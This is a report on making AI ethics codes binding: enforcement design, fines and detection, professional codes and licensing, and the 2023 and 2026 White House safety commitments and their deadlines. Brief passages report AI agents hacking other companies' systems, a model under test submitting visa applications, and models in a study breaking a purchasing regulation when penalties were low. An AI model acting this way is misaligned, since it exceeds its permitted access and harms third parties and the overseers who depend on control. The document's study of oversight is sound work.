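# Binding ethical codes for AI development: what they require, how they are enforced, and how they rank beside job loss and takeover

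## What makes an ethical code binding

An ethical code for artificial intelligence is a written set of duties or values meant to guide the people who build or use AI systems. Governments, companies, universities and professional bodies have published hundreds of these codes, and in most cases the publisher can abandon its code whenever it likes. A code is binding when a party must comply even if it no longer wants to, and when a breach has a consequence. Some people want to make the existing codes binding, while others doubt that this should take priority over addressing the jobs AI may destroy or the danger that AI systems escape human control.

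### From a principle to a duty

Google's *AI Principles*, as worded before a 2025 revision, address accountability to people by promising to design systems that offer "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal" and remain under "appropriate human direction and control". It would be very hard to show that Google had broken this promise, because Google decides what is appropriate. The promise also includes no deadline, no named officer, and no specified record that an outsider could ask to see.

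American credit law applies the same idea much more exactly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a creditor 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the decision. A creditor who refuses must write to the applicant and either state the specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. The creditor must name the factors that the scoring system actually used, not just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

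Google's principle could follow this pattern. For example, it could say that a company using an AI model to screen tenants must write to any applicant it refuses within 30 days, giving the principal reasons and the name of an employee with the power to reverse the decision. The company must also keep the letter, and the record of any review, for five years. An inspector would then know which company to visit and which files to check, and could tell whether the letter was sent on time.

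The new duty protects only rejected tenants, so a lawmaker would need many such duties to cover everything the original principle covers. A company can also comply without telling people much. For example, the CFPB lets a creditor give "age of automobile" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

OMB, the White House budget office, issued broader rules for US federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum. It gave each agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 365 days to document that it follows minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The documentation includes an impact assessment, comments from a reviewer who took no part in development, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. An agency that cannot meet the minimum must stop using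 the AI function. Agencies still have some discretion, since they must offer people a human review and a chance to appeal only "when appropriate", and the chief AI officer can waive requirements after a written risk assessment.

Google's vaguer style was the norm in the years when AI principles spread. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena counted 84 guideline documents, 88 percent of them released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but the drafters disagreed about what these terms meant and how to act on them. In *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues gathered 200 documents from 37 countries and judged most of them generic and non-binding. Haas and Gießler (*In the realm of paper tigers*, 2020) reviewed more than 160 guidelines for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and found practical enforcement mechanisms in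 ten. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) reached 173 entries, and the group has since stopped maintaining it.

### Four kinds of bond

A party can owe a duty in four ways, and the consequences of a breach differ a good deal. Several examples below draw on *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (Baker, 2021), a brief for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

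- Moral: a researcher endorses the Asilomar principles, which a conference of scientists and ethicists drafted in 2017, and faces blame but no penalty for cutting corners on safety.
- Professional: an American lawyer who is careless with a client's secrets when using an AI tool can lose the state licence to practise.
- Contractual: a university accepts a research grant with an ethics condition, and the funder can withdraw the money if the university ignores it.
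- Legal: a creditor who refuses a loan and withholds the reasons breaks a federal regulation, whatever the creditor may have promised.

The professional bond is weaker in AI than in law. The University of Oxford researchers who studied codes of ethics for AI note that the field is so diverse that it may have no corresponding professional body, though many of its engineers belong to engineering associations. Brent Mittelstadt, also of Oxford, draws a similar contrast with medicine. Baker also complains that binding professional codes tend to contain only the minimum that everyone could agree on, while worries about bias, privacy and transparency end up in non-binding guidelines.

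A voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges a company to make, can turn from a moral bond into a legal one without any new statute on AI. The Australian law firm Sprintlaw warns clients that mentioning a voluntary code in customer terms may make it part of the contract. A business that claims in its advertising to follow a code and then ignores it may also be misleading consumers, which Australian law forbids. But this depends on somebody noticing that the company isn't keeping its promise, and it does little about a company that withdraws the promise before breaking it.

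### Five parts of an enforceable code

To be enforceable, a code must name who it binds, set duties specific enough to test, and provide for compliance checks, penalties and appeals. Consumer regulators recommend similar elements for codes in other industries. The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, tells those drafting voluntary codes to decide who the code covers, which committee will oversee it, what data will track its effect and what penalties members will face. Consumer Affairs Victoria's guidelines, which are based on the ACCC's, cover complaint handling under a separate heading.

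AI guidelines often don't even say whom they address. Jobin and colleagues found that 13 of 84 documents did not specify an audience. Different ones among the others held developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry" responsible for what AI does. In Baker's workplace example, programmers may be responsible for a security flaw, but the security officer is held accountable for it.

Who checks compliance matters as much as whether anyone does. OMB's independent reviewer works for the agency under review, which falls short of an external audit, an examination by an outside body. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profits were the main advocates of audits, while private companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

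A sanction may be a fine, expulsion from a profession, loss of funding or an order to stop. A person wronged by an AI system's decision must be able to appeal to someone who can overturn it. A developer accused of a breach must also be able to appeal the finding, since inspectors make mistakes too.

Most codes fail on the remaining element, the duty itself. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the main professional association in the field, has its members promise to "strive to comply" with ethical design. Baker compares this to a United Nations resolution that "calls on" states to take "appropriate" action. In the CSET brief, Baker recommends that codes list indicative actions, which are examples of conduct that would satisfy each requirement. Without them, each developer will define words like "reasonable" or "public safety" to suit its own values, and the lowest standard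 will prevail. For a principle of equality, an indicative action might be to train a facial recognition system on data with a meaningful cross-section of genders and races.

This is a clear improvement, though an inspector could still dispute what "meaningful" means in that example. A real test would need a number, perhaps a maximum gap in error rates between groups. Lists can also become outdated. Baker makes this point about American biotechnology regulation, which covers only listed items and would suit a fast-moving technology badly. An indicative list avoids most of this problem if everyone understands it as a set of examples and the general duty still applies to unforeseen cases.

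A more serious objection is that lists can weaken the duty. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how regulators who publish guidance often state or imply that a firm which followed it will only have to correct the failure going forward. An apparently absolute obligation to avoid some harm then becomes a duty of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but falls well short of a guarantee. This weakens a code that began as an absolute legal duty, but most AI codes began only as encouragement to try, so a due diligence standard would make them much stricter.

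### When a fine deters

The standard economic account of sanctions goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Gary Becker gave it mathematical form in *Crime and Punishment* in 1968. In its simplest version, a fine deters a breach only if

*p* × *f* > *g*

Here *g* is the gain from the breach, including any money saved by skipping a precaution, *f* is the fine, and *p* is the probability that an enforcer detects the breach and collects the fine. Suppose a developer can save $20 million by leaving out a safety test, and one such omission in ten is detected and fined. The fine must exceed $200 million to deter the breach. If it is $100 million, the expected cost of cheating is $10 million, less than the saving, so a developer who cares only about money will cheat.

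In the basic model of *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), the ideal fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. The paper adds that a smaller fine will deter people who dislike risk and, more importantly, that no fine can exceed what the offender owns. A breach that does $5 billion of damage and has a one-in-ten chance of detection would call for a fine of $50 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Once the fine would take everything the offender owns, only better detection can strengthen the deterrent. The European Union's AI Act ties its highest fines to worldwide turnover and California's law on safety frameworks caps them at a fixed sum, but a calculating company will discount either figure by its chance of escaping detection.

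In the model, some breaches are also worth permitting. If the fine is set at the ideal level, a firm whose gain exceeds the harm will commit the breach and pay the fine, and Polinsky and Shavell count that as the best outcome. Few people who write ethical codes would agree. They usually want a ban on covert surveillance, for example, to hold even when the surveillance is very profitable, which requires a higher fine.

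Detection need not be close to certain to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a pact between two countries to restrain AI development. If inspectors make *m* findings a month on average and a cheating country needs *w* months to secure its advantage, they catch it in time with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. With a window of 12 months, about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months, is enough to make cheating unattractive in the model, although the probability of catching a cheat in time is only 32 percent. Cutting the chance of successful cheating from 68 percent to 5 percent would take about 0.25 findings a month, nearly eight times the rate. A deterrent that satisfies the inequality may therefore still be far too weak where a single success would be a catastrophe.

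The inequality omits at least three things, one of which is reputation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Facebook lost roughly $100 billion in market value in the two weeks after the public learned, in March 2018, that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested users' data. The largest European privacy fine the book mentions, against Facebook's parent company in 2023, was much smaller, at €1.2 billion. Some of the fall in market value presumably reflected investors' fear of regulation, so damage to reputation doesn't account for all of it.

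Court orders are also missing. A company can budget for a fine and carry on, but an order to withdraw a product removes the gain altogether.

The last thing that makes a code binding is conscience. Many people keep rules they could profit from breaking, and attaching a penalty may weaken that habit by turning an obligation into a calculation. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports this effect in AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The experimenters gave twelve models a purchasing job, an environmental regulation to follow, and a list of suppliers on which the certified ones cost nearly twice as much as the rest. Under identical conditions, compliance differed by as much as 46 percentage points between models. Some followed the regulation however the experimenters worded it, while others broke it when the penalty was low. These results are not a reliable guide to how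 a company board would behave, but they suggest that a code's designer should consider how a penalty will be understood as well as how large it is.

### Three concerns and four kinds of priority

Whether such codes deserve priority depends on which other concerns they are ranked against. In this dispute, "ethical questions" usually means questions about present harms from AI, such as discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and the exploitation of workers. Employment disruption means job loss, lower pay or worse work caused by AI. Takeover means that AI systems act outside human control and humans cannot regain it.

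The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* treats employment and superintelligence as topics within AI ethics, alongside privacy and bias. Under that usage, it makes no sense to rank ethics ahead of jobs, because jobs are part of ethics. The entry adds that job loss is not in itself an ethical problem, but whether it is permissible in given circumstances is. For example, when a firm replaces its staff with software, what it owes them is an ethical question.

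The concerns also overlap in practice. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions to hire or dismiss federal employees, so one set of safeguards covers both unfair treatment and lost work. Human control over AI protects loan applicants from unexplained refusals, and a takeover would end that control. But some measures address only one concern, such as giving a rejected tenant written reasons or testing whether a system evades its operators. When measures compete for the same resources, somebody still has to choose between them.

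Binding codes, job loss and takeover compete for priority, but it is often unclear whether "priority" means public attention, money or legislative time. Public attention is the easiest to measure and perhaps the least informative. Only 6 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed invoked solidarity, mostly in connection with the labour market, but public bodies also raised the labour market under the heading of justice. Counting only the documents on solidarity would understate the attention that drafters gave to jobs. Money can fund research or inspectors, who make violations more likely to be detected. Legislative time is limited even when a parliament has a large budget, because it can pass only so many bills in a session.

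Finally, it can mean order in time, and what comes first need not matter most. OMB wanted chief AI officers in place ten months before agencies had to document their safeguards, because someone had to oversee the work. A government could begin with rules on discrimination because it already knows how to write them, even if it believes takeover is the greater danger. It could also start work on takeover early because the research will take years, and still spend most of its money on people whom AI is harming now.

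## Professional codes and whether they change decisions

Computing had a professional code decades before the wave of AI principles. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and practitioners, adopted one in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. In January 2019 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, adopted the 2018 text with few changes.

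### The ACM and AAAI codes

ACM's 2018 code begins with seven general principles. Computing professionals should contribute to human well-being, avoid harm, be honest, avoid discrimination, credit other people's work, respect privacy and keep confidences. Later sections cover competence, the evaluation of systems and the duties of managers. A professional who sees signs that a system might cause harm must report them, and if the people in charge do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle.

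AAAI mostly replaced "computing professional" in the ACM code with "AI professional", but it also made a substantive change to the rule on personal data. The ACM code allows personal data to be used only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, while the AAAI code requires its use to comply with applicable law, which may require very little in a country with weak privacy rules.

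The duty that applies most directly to AI developers is to take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. Taken strictly, this would oblige the developers of a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, to keep testing it for as long as people use it. But neither code specifies how often they should test, what method they should use, or who should see the results.

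Both societies' codes also address far more people than the societies can discipline. AAAI wrote its code for everyone who uses AI "in an impactful way", including students and influencers, but it can suspend or expel only members.

### What happens after a complaint

ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics handles complaints. Under ACM's procedures as they stood in 2022, a complainant must normally file within 180 days of the alleged breach. The committee's chair can dismiss the complaint, offer the member a way to put things right, or open an inquiry, which should take about six months. If the chair finds a breach and the member contests it, the case can go to a hearing before ACM's governing Council or a panel of three Council members. The Council must find that the breach more likely than not occurred, and three-quarters of all its members must vote for a sanction. Sanctions range from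 a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans on attending conferences or publishing. The member then has 30 days to appeal. Appeals now go to ACM's Appeals Committee, whose decision is final.

AAAI's code has a much shorter procedure. A member who notices a breach "should consider" reporting it, and the Executive Council or a committee it appoints may review the report. Expulsion is again the worst penalty in the code.

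ACM has a respectable system of penalties and appeals, but it has no inspectors and relies on complaints. Its chief executive and the ethics chair can also decline any complaint, for example because a court or government is already handling the matter. Courts and government would probably both take up a serious AI accident, so ACM might never rule on it.

ACM receives few complaints under its code. In 2023 Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reported five to ten a year, of which two to five were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM keeps most cases confidential, and its lawyers warned that disclosing more would carry a significant risk of defamation claims. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many complaints, if any, concern AI products.

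One case that ACM did publicise concerned scholarly misconduct rather than a harmful product. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM, the Council voted unanimously in June 2021 to revoke the membership of Tao Li, a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. ACM found that Li had leaked reviewers' names and scores to a graduate student, had the student draft favourable comments for reviewers to post, and coerced the student into publishing a paper after the student raised concerns about its results. Li may not publish with ACM until 2036. Most complaints that ACM receives under its separate publication rules also concern scholarly misconduct. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 82 new claims for the 2025 financial year, 62 of them about authorship or plagiarism.

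A publishing ban of that length can damage a professor's career, but a developer at an AI company may never publish with ACM and need not belong to it. As Mittelstadt pointed out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), expulsion doesn't stop anyone from working in a job that requires no licence, and software engineering requires none, with some national exceptions. An expelled developer can then keep working, whereas a doctor who loses a medical licence must stop treating patients. For such developers, the fine *f* in the deterrence inequality is close to zero, so catching more offenders would achieve little.

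### The 2018 experiment

A code might still influence developers through their conscience. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professional developers with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told 29 students and 49 professionals that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and let them open the full text. They told the control group, 34 students and 56 professionals, only that the company had strong ethical standards.

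Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, each of which briefly described a dilemma and offered two possible actions and an "unsure" option. The researchers based seven on questions that programmers had posted to an online forum and adapted four from an earlier study of business students. Topics included collecting user data, being honest with customers and the responsibility to report problems. Two vignettes resembled recent scandals. In one, the developer could copy the company's code to a personal drive to work on it at home, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had taken code home before leaving for a rival. The other involved software that cheats on a test, as Volkswagen's did to hide its diesel cars' emissions.

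The ACM code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In the Waymo vignette, 84 percent of the professionals who had seen the ACM code chose to stay late at work instead of copying the source code, the same share as among those who had not seen it. In the Volkswagen vignette, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the ACM code were willing to build the cheating software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. The result held when the researchers excluded two students who had barely looked at the ACM code.

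Later writers have relied heavily on this finding. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it alongside other studies as support for the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion, mainly because it was small. On the vignette about reporting problems, 71 percent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first option, against 59 percent of the controls. That difference could be chance or a useful effect. With groups of this size, and opinion evenly divided, a gap would have to be about 27 percentage points to have a four-in-five chance of being statistically significant, and the researchers' correction for running many tests makes the required gap even larger.

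The control group also heard about strong ethical standards, so the study compared the ACM code with a general appeal to ethics. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work, and could not propose a third course of action. They faced no penalty for ignoring the code. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain some of this disagreement. It found that a code's mere existence had no discernible effect, but that codes helped when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

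Only 39 of the 105 professionals and 24 of the 63 students in the study said they already knew ACM had a code of ethics.

News stories may influence decisions more than codes do. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal behind the vignette would build the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Ethics in Decision Making* (2022), a summary for practitioners, rightly stresses how small this sample was. Students who follow such stories may also already care more about ethics.

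Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since, or run a comparable one on people who build AI models. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) comes nearest, but it examines how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs. It cites two relevant studies of working engineers. Widder and Nafus found that software engineers see the ethical consequences of their work as arising many steps further along the AI supply chain. Widder and other colleagues found that engineers who did identify a problem often lacked the power to address it. If that is typical, many developers would be unable to act on a code even if it were better known.

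### Four things medicine has

AI codes have borrowed from medicine, the obvious model for a profession bound by ethics. Mittelstadt noted that many codes had converged on principles close to the four classic principles of medical ethics, but argued that AI development lacked the conditions that make those principles work in medicine.

First, doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and the law gives them a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests ahead of their own. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and those in private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops hospitals from sacrificing patients to budgets and drug companies from sacrificing them to profits. The difference between medicine and AI development has probably grown since 2019. The developer of a tool for reading X-rays knows whose health is at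 stake, while the developer of a general-purpose model may be serving a hospital, an advertiser and an army at the same time.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has revised it as values and treatments changed. Atrocities forced some of the largest changes in medical ethics. Nazi experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study contributed to the Belmont Report of 1978. AI development has no similar history, and AAAI's decision to adapt another society's code supports Mittelstadt's point. Established professions that use AI are better placed to develop codes for it because they already have institutions that can help. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026), for instance, calls on the councils that regulate Brazilian engineers to help develop guidelines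 and codes of conduct for AI.

Mittelstadt's third gap is the lack of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Agreeing that a hiring tool should be fair doesn't settle whether it should select men and women at equal rates or be equally accurate for both, so that choice needs its own justification. Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards and precedents to help with such choices. In 2019 the equivalent methods for AI existed mostly in universities, away from commercial deadlines. Governments have since imposed some of their own, including the impact assessments that OMB demands of federal agencies and China's compulsory ethics review. The spread of these methods does not yet show that they produce better systems.

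The last gap, accountability, has narrowed the most. A patient can sue a negligent doctor and a medical board can end the doctor's career, whereas in 2019 AI developers faced little beyond data protection law. The European Union and California have since placed legal duties on companies that develop AI. However, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) observes that current legislation regulates AI systems but not professional credentials, so an engineer responsible for a breach can keep practising even though the company may have to pay for it.

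### Licences and oaths

Mittelstadt suggested considering licences for developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. He thought it odd to license professionals who serve the public but not the developers of systems meant to replace those professionals' judgement.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes a broader scheme in which engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, would develop technical standards for each field of use, and would police one another. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants controls that shape engineering decisions before a product exists, because most current proposals deal with finished products. Fordham reports that a technology policy adviser brought up the paper at a US Senate subcommittee hearing. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, notes that people have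 argued for decades over whether software engineers should need licences like lawyers and architects. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, reports a Fordham law professor's case for a code that would help developers resist pressure for profit.

An oath on its own creates only a moral obligation. Under a licensing system, an engineer who breached the code could lose their career, not just a professional membership. A licence could also help engineers resist pressure from employers, since a company that legally needed a licensed engineer's signature to release a model couldn't simply overrule one who refused. The company might look for a more compliant engineer, so the licensing board would need to see refusals as well as approvals.

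The most common objection to licensing AI developers is that there is no settled body of knowledge to examine them on. Software engineering has no agreed standard of care, AI developers come from many disciplines, and no single person fully understands a large system. This is a strong argument against one licence for everyone who works on AI, but a weaker one against a licence for a narrow field such as medical AI, where examiners could test knowledge of the relevant law, testing methods and known failures. Doctors also adopted a code before their profession's ethics were complete. The 1847 code dealt mainly with professional conduct, and much of today's concern for patients' autonomy came in later revisions.

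Licensing is harder to enforce across borders. If a team works in three countries, a licensing board in one cannot discipline the members in the other two, and a company could move the regulated work abroad. Lawmakers could address this by requiring that an engineer licensed in the country approve any model offered there, wherever the rest of the team works. That engineer would be responsible for colleagues' work, and would need access to their records and time to check them.

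A deeper problem is that employers make many of the decisions that matter. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020), for example, classes whether a company should develop a particular tool at all as a question of business ethics, outside the individual developer's domain. At Volkswagen, according to McNamara and colleagues, engineers objected to the cheating software but took their concerns only to management, not to the authorities. A licence might have given them a reason to go further, and whistleblower protection of the kind in California's law on safety frameworks would make doing so less risky. But a licensing board can't set a company's budget or choose its products. Mittelstadt, who supports licensing, also wants AI ethics to become an ethics of businesses, because a focus on individual wrongdoers diverts attention from harmful business models.

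The newest objection is that AI systems now write much of the code. Lovén asks what a licence certifies when the licensed person did not produce the work. Senior engineers have always approved code written by juniors, but AI produces far more of it, and an engineer who approves thousands of lines an hour is certifying very little. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* argues that AI cannot be a moral or legal agent, so the engineer must be accountable for the objectives, assumptions, intermediate decisions and checks as well as the final output.

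Lovén suggests several ways to adapt. A credential could cover one specific AI-assisted workflow, much as a pilot's type rating covers one type of aircraft. It could make the holder strictly liable (liable even without negligence) for any AI output they sign. Or auditors could certify the workflow itself. Strict liability would be the simplest to write into law, but few individuals could pay for the damage a widely used model might do, so the engineer would need insurance or a company's financial backing.

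Another option is to license the AI model itself. Bergman, in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, describes how this might work for a model providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The model would have to match the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases, before receiving a licence for defined tasks, renewable every year or two. The supervised period is the most useful part, since a high exam mark is weak evidence of how a model will behave with patients in that clinic. Withdrawing the licence would also take the model out of service there, a sanction that neither ACM nor AAAI can impose.

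## The pledges of 2026: the White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

A licensing board can discipline an engineer but has no power over the engineer's employer. Companies have mostly taken on ethical duties by making promises. The largest AI developers made two sets of promises to the White House, in 2023 and 2026, and several also contributed to principles that a British foundation published in December 2026.

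### The 2023 commitments and their scores

In July 2023 seven companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, to share what they learned about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy). They also agreed to encourage outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered much the same issues, but the commitments provided for no inspector and no penalty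 for breaking them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 52 percent. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 percent, so even the companies that disclosed something left a good deal out.

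A zero on this rubric means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. How much an outsider can learn from a company's silence depends on how likely a compliant company is to publish evidence. Suppose that four companies in five protect their weights properly. Describing the defences could help a thief, so perhaps only 30 percent of those companies publish evidence, while 5 percent of the others publish exaggerated claims. Silence then lowers the chance that a company is complying only from 80 percent to about 75 percent. Companies have more reason to publicise testing before release. If 90 percent of the companies that test properly publish evidence, and 20 percent of those that don't, silence lowers the chance from 80 percent to 33 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why the lowest scores in the study may be the least informative.

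A high score can overstate compliance, since a company can publish a good policy and ignore it. Some of the commitments also fit some signatories poorly. For example, a company that builds products on another developer's model may have no weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that account for these supply chains, and want companies to disclose how they meet them in a form that others can verify. A company could, for instance, publish an outside assessor's verdict on how well it protects its weights without describing the defences.

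### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

By September 2026 President Donald Trump's administration was under pressure to act on AI safety. OpenAI had reported that its AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic had reported hacks by its agents too. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and about 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good.

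On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with six companies. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

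Trump posted the text on Truth Social, his social media site. Each company made four commitments:

- to set up "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how far they pursue the goals their developers intend
- to give the staff who oversee this enough power to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- to work with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls are working
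- to create a committee of its board of directors to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

The four points are much narrower than the 2023 list. They all concern whether a company can keep its own models under control, and they leave out bias, the labelling of AI-generated images and the use of AI against disease. On control, they go further than the 2023 promises, which had outsiders test models but didn't assign anyone to audit the company's safeguards.

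Whether safety staff have enough power may matter more than it seems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees' concerns about the security of its models went unheeded months before the Hugging Face hack. A safety team that can only advise would still count as a "team", but it might have changed nothing in that case. A stricter commitment would specify who can stop a release and who can overrule that person.

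Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is accurate in this report's terms because a signatory that breaks its word deserves blame but faces no set penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it to reporters as a statement of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations". Trump expected the companies to comply because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong and because they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

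Rivals can police one another to some extent by testing each other's public models and hiring each other's staff, and they may win customers from a competitor's scandal. But they can't inspect a rival's internal controls or read its audit reports, and a company with weak controls of its own has a reason to keep quiet about someone else's. Trump also named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would catch people who used AI to do harm. As Duball notes, he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which has the most experience with companies that break their promises to the public.

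### Who oversees the accord

At the White House meeting, Trump said he was considering a board of ten people to police AI safety. Within a week he had announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

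An incident at Anthropic had already prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By 16 October the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It did not say what the consequences would be. Still, senior officials can telephone a chief executive, and their departments buy AI systems, which gives them influence that the text of the 2023 commitments never provided.

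The same closeness could make the overseers lenient. According to The Straits Times, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee supporting Trump. Brockman and his wife together gave $25 million. These donations are not evidence that anyone has bought leniency, but a statutory regulator with published procedures and officials a president could not easily dismiss would raise fewer doubts.

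### The December deadlines

The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on some, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring auditors. The White House published the dates that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them in full. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that still calls the accord "nonbinding". The dates appear below beside the evidence an outsider could ask for.

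| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of the team's head and its powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the date of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
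| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | The date of the meeting |

These dates are an improvement. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask Meta who its auditor is, and refusing to answer would embarrass the company. The last commitment is weaker than the others because a company only has to "aim" to hold a meeting, so it can miss the date and still keep its word.

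The audit is the most important of the commitments and the least complete, and the signatories still have much to settle. It resembles the system for company accounts in the United States, where managers maintain internal controls, an outside auditor examines them, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditor. Congress wrote much of that system into law in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

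They have not said who may act as an auditor. A federal board registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies, and the law bars those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so an honest report could have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee. No comparable board registers AI safety auditors. A signatory could hire either a demanding research group or a consultancy that hopes to sell it other services.

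The auditor's access is also unsettled. An auditor who sees only released models can say little about unreleased ones, which a company's staff may use for months before the public does. To judge whether controls work, an auditor would need access to those unreleased models, the logs of past incidents, and private conversations with the people who run the tests. American law forbids company officers to mislead their financial auditors, but an AI safety auditor would have to rely on whatever the contract provides.

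As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. Large American companies, by contrast, must file audited accounts within 60 days of the end of their financial year. Speed matters even more for AI, because developers often replace a frontier model within months, and even a thorough report protects very few people once nobody uses the model.

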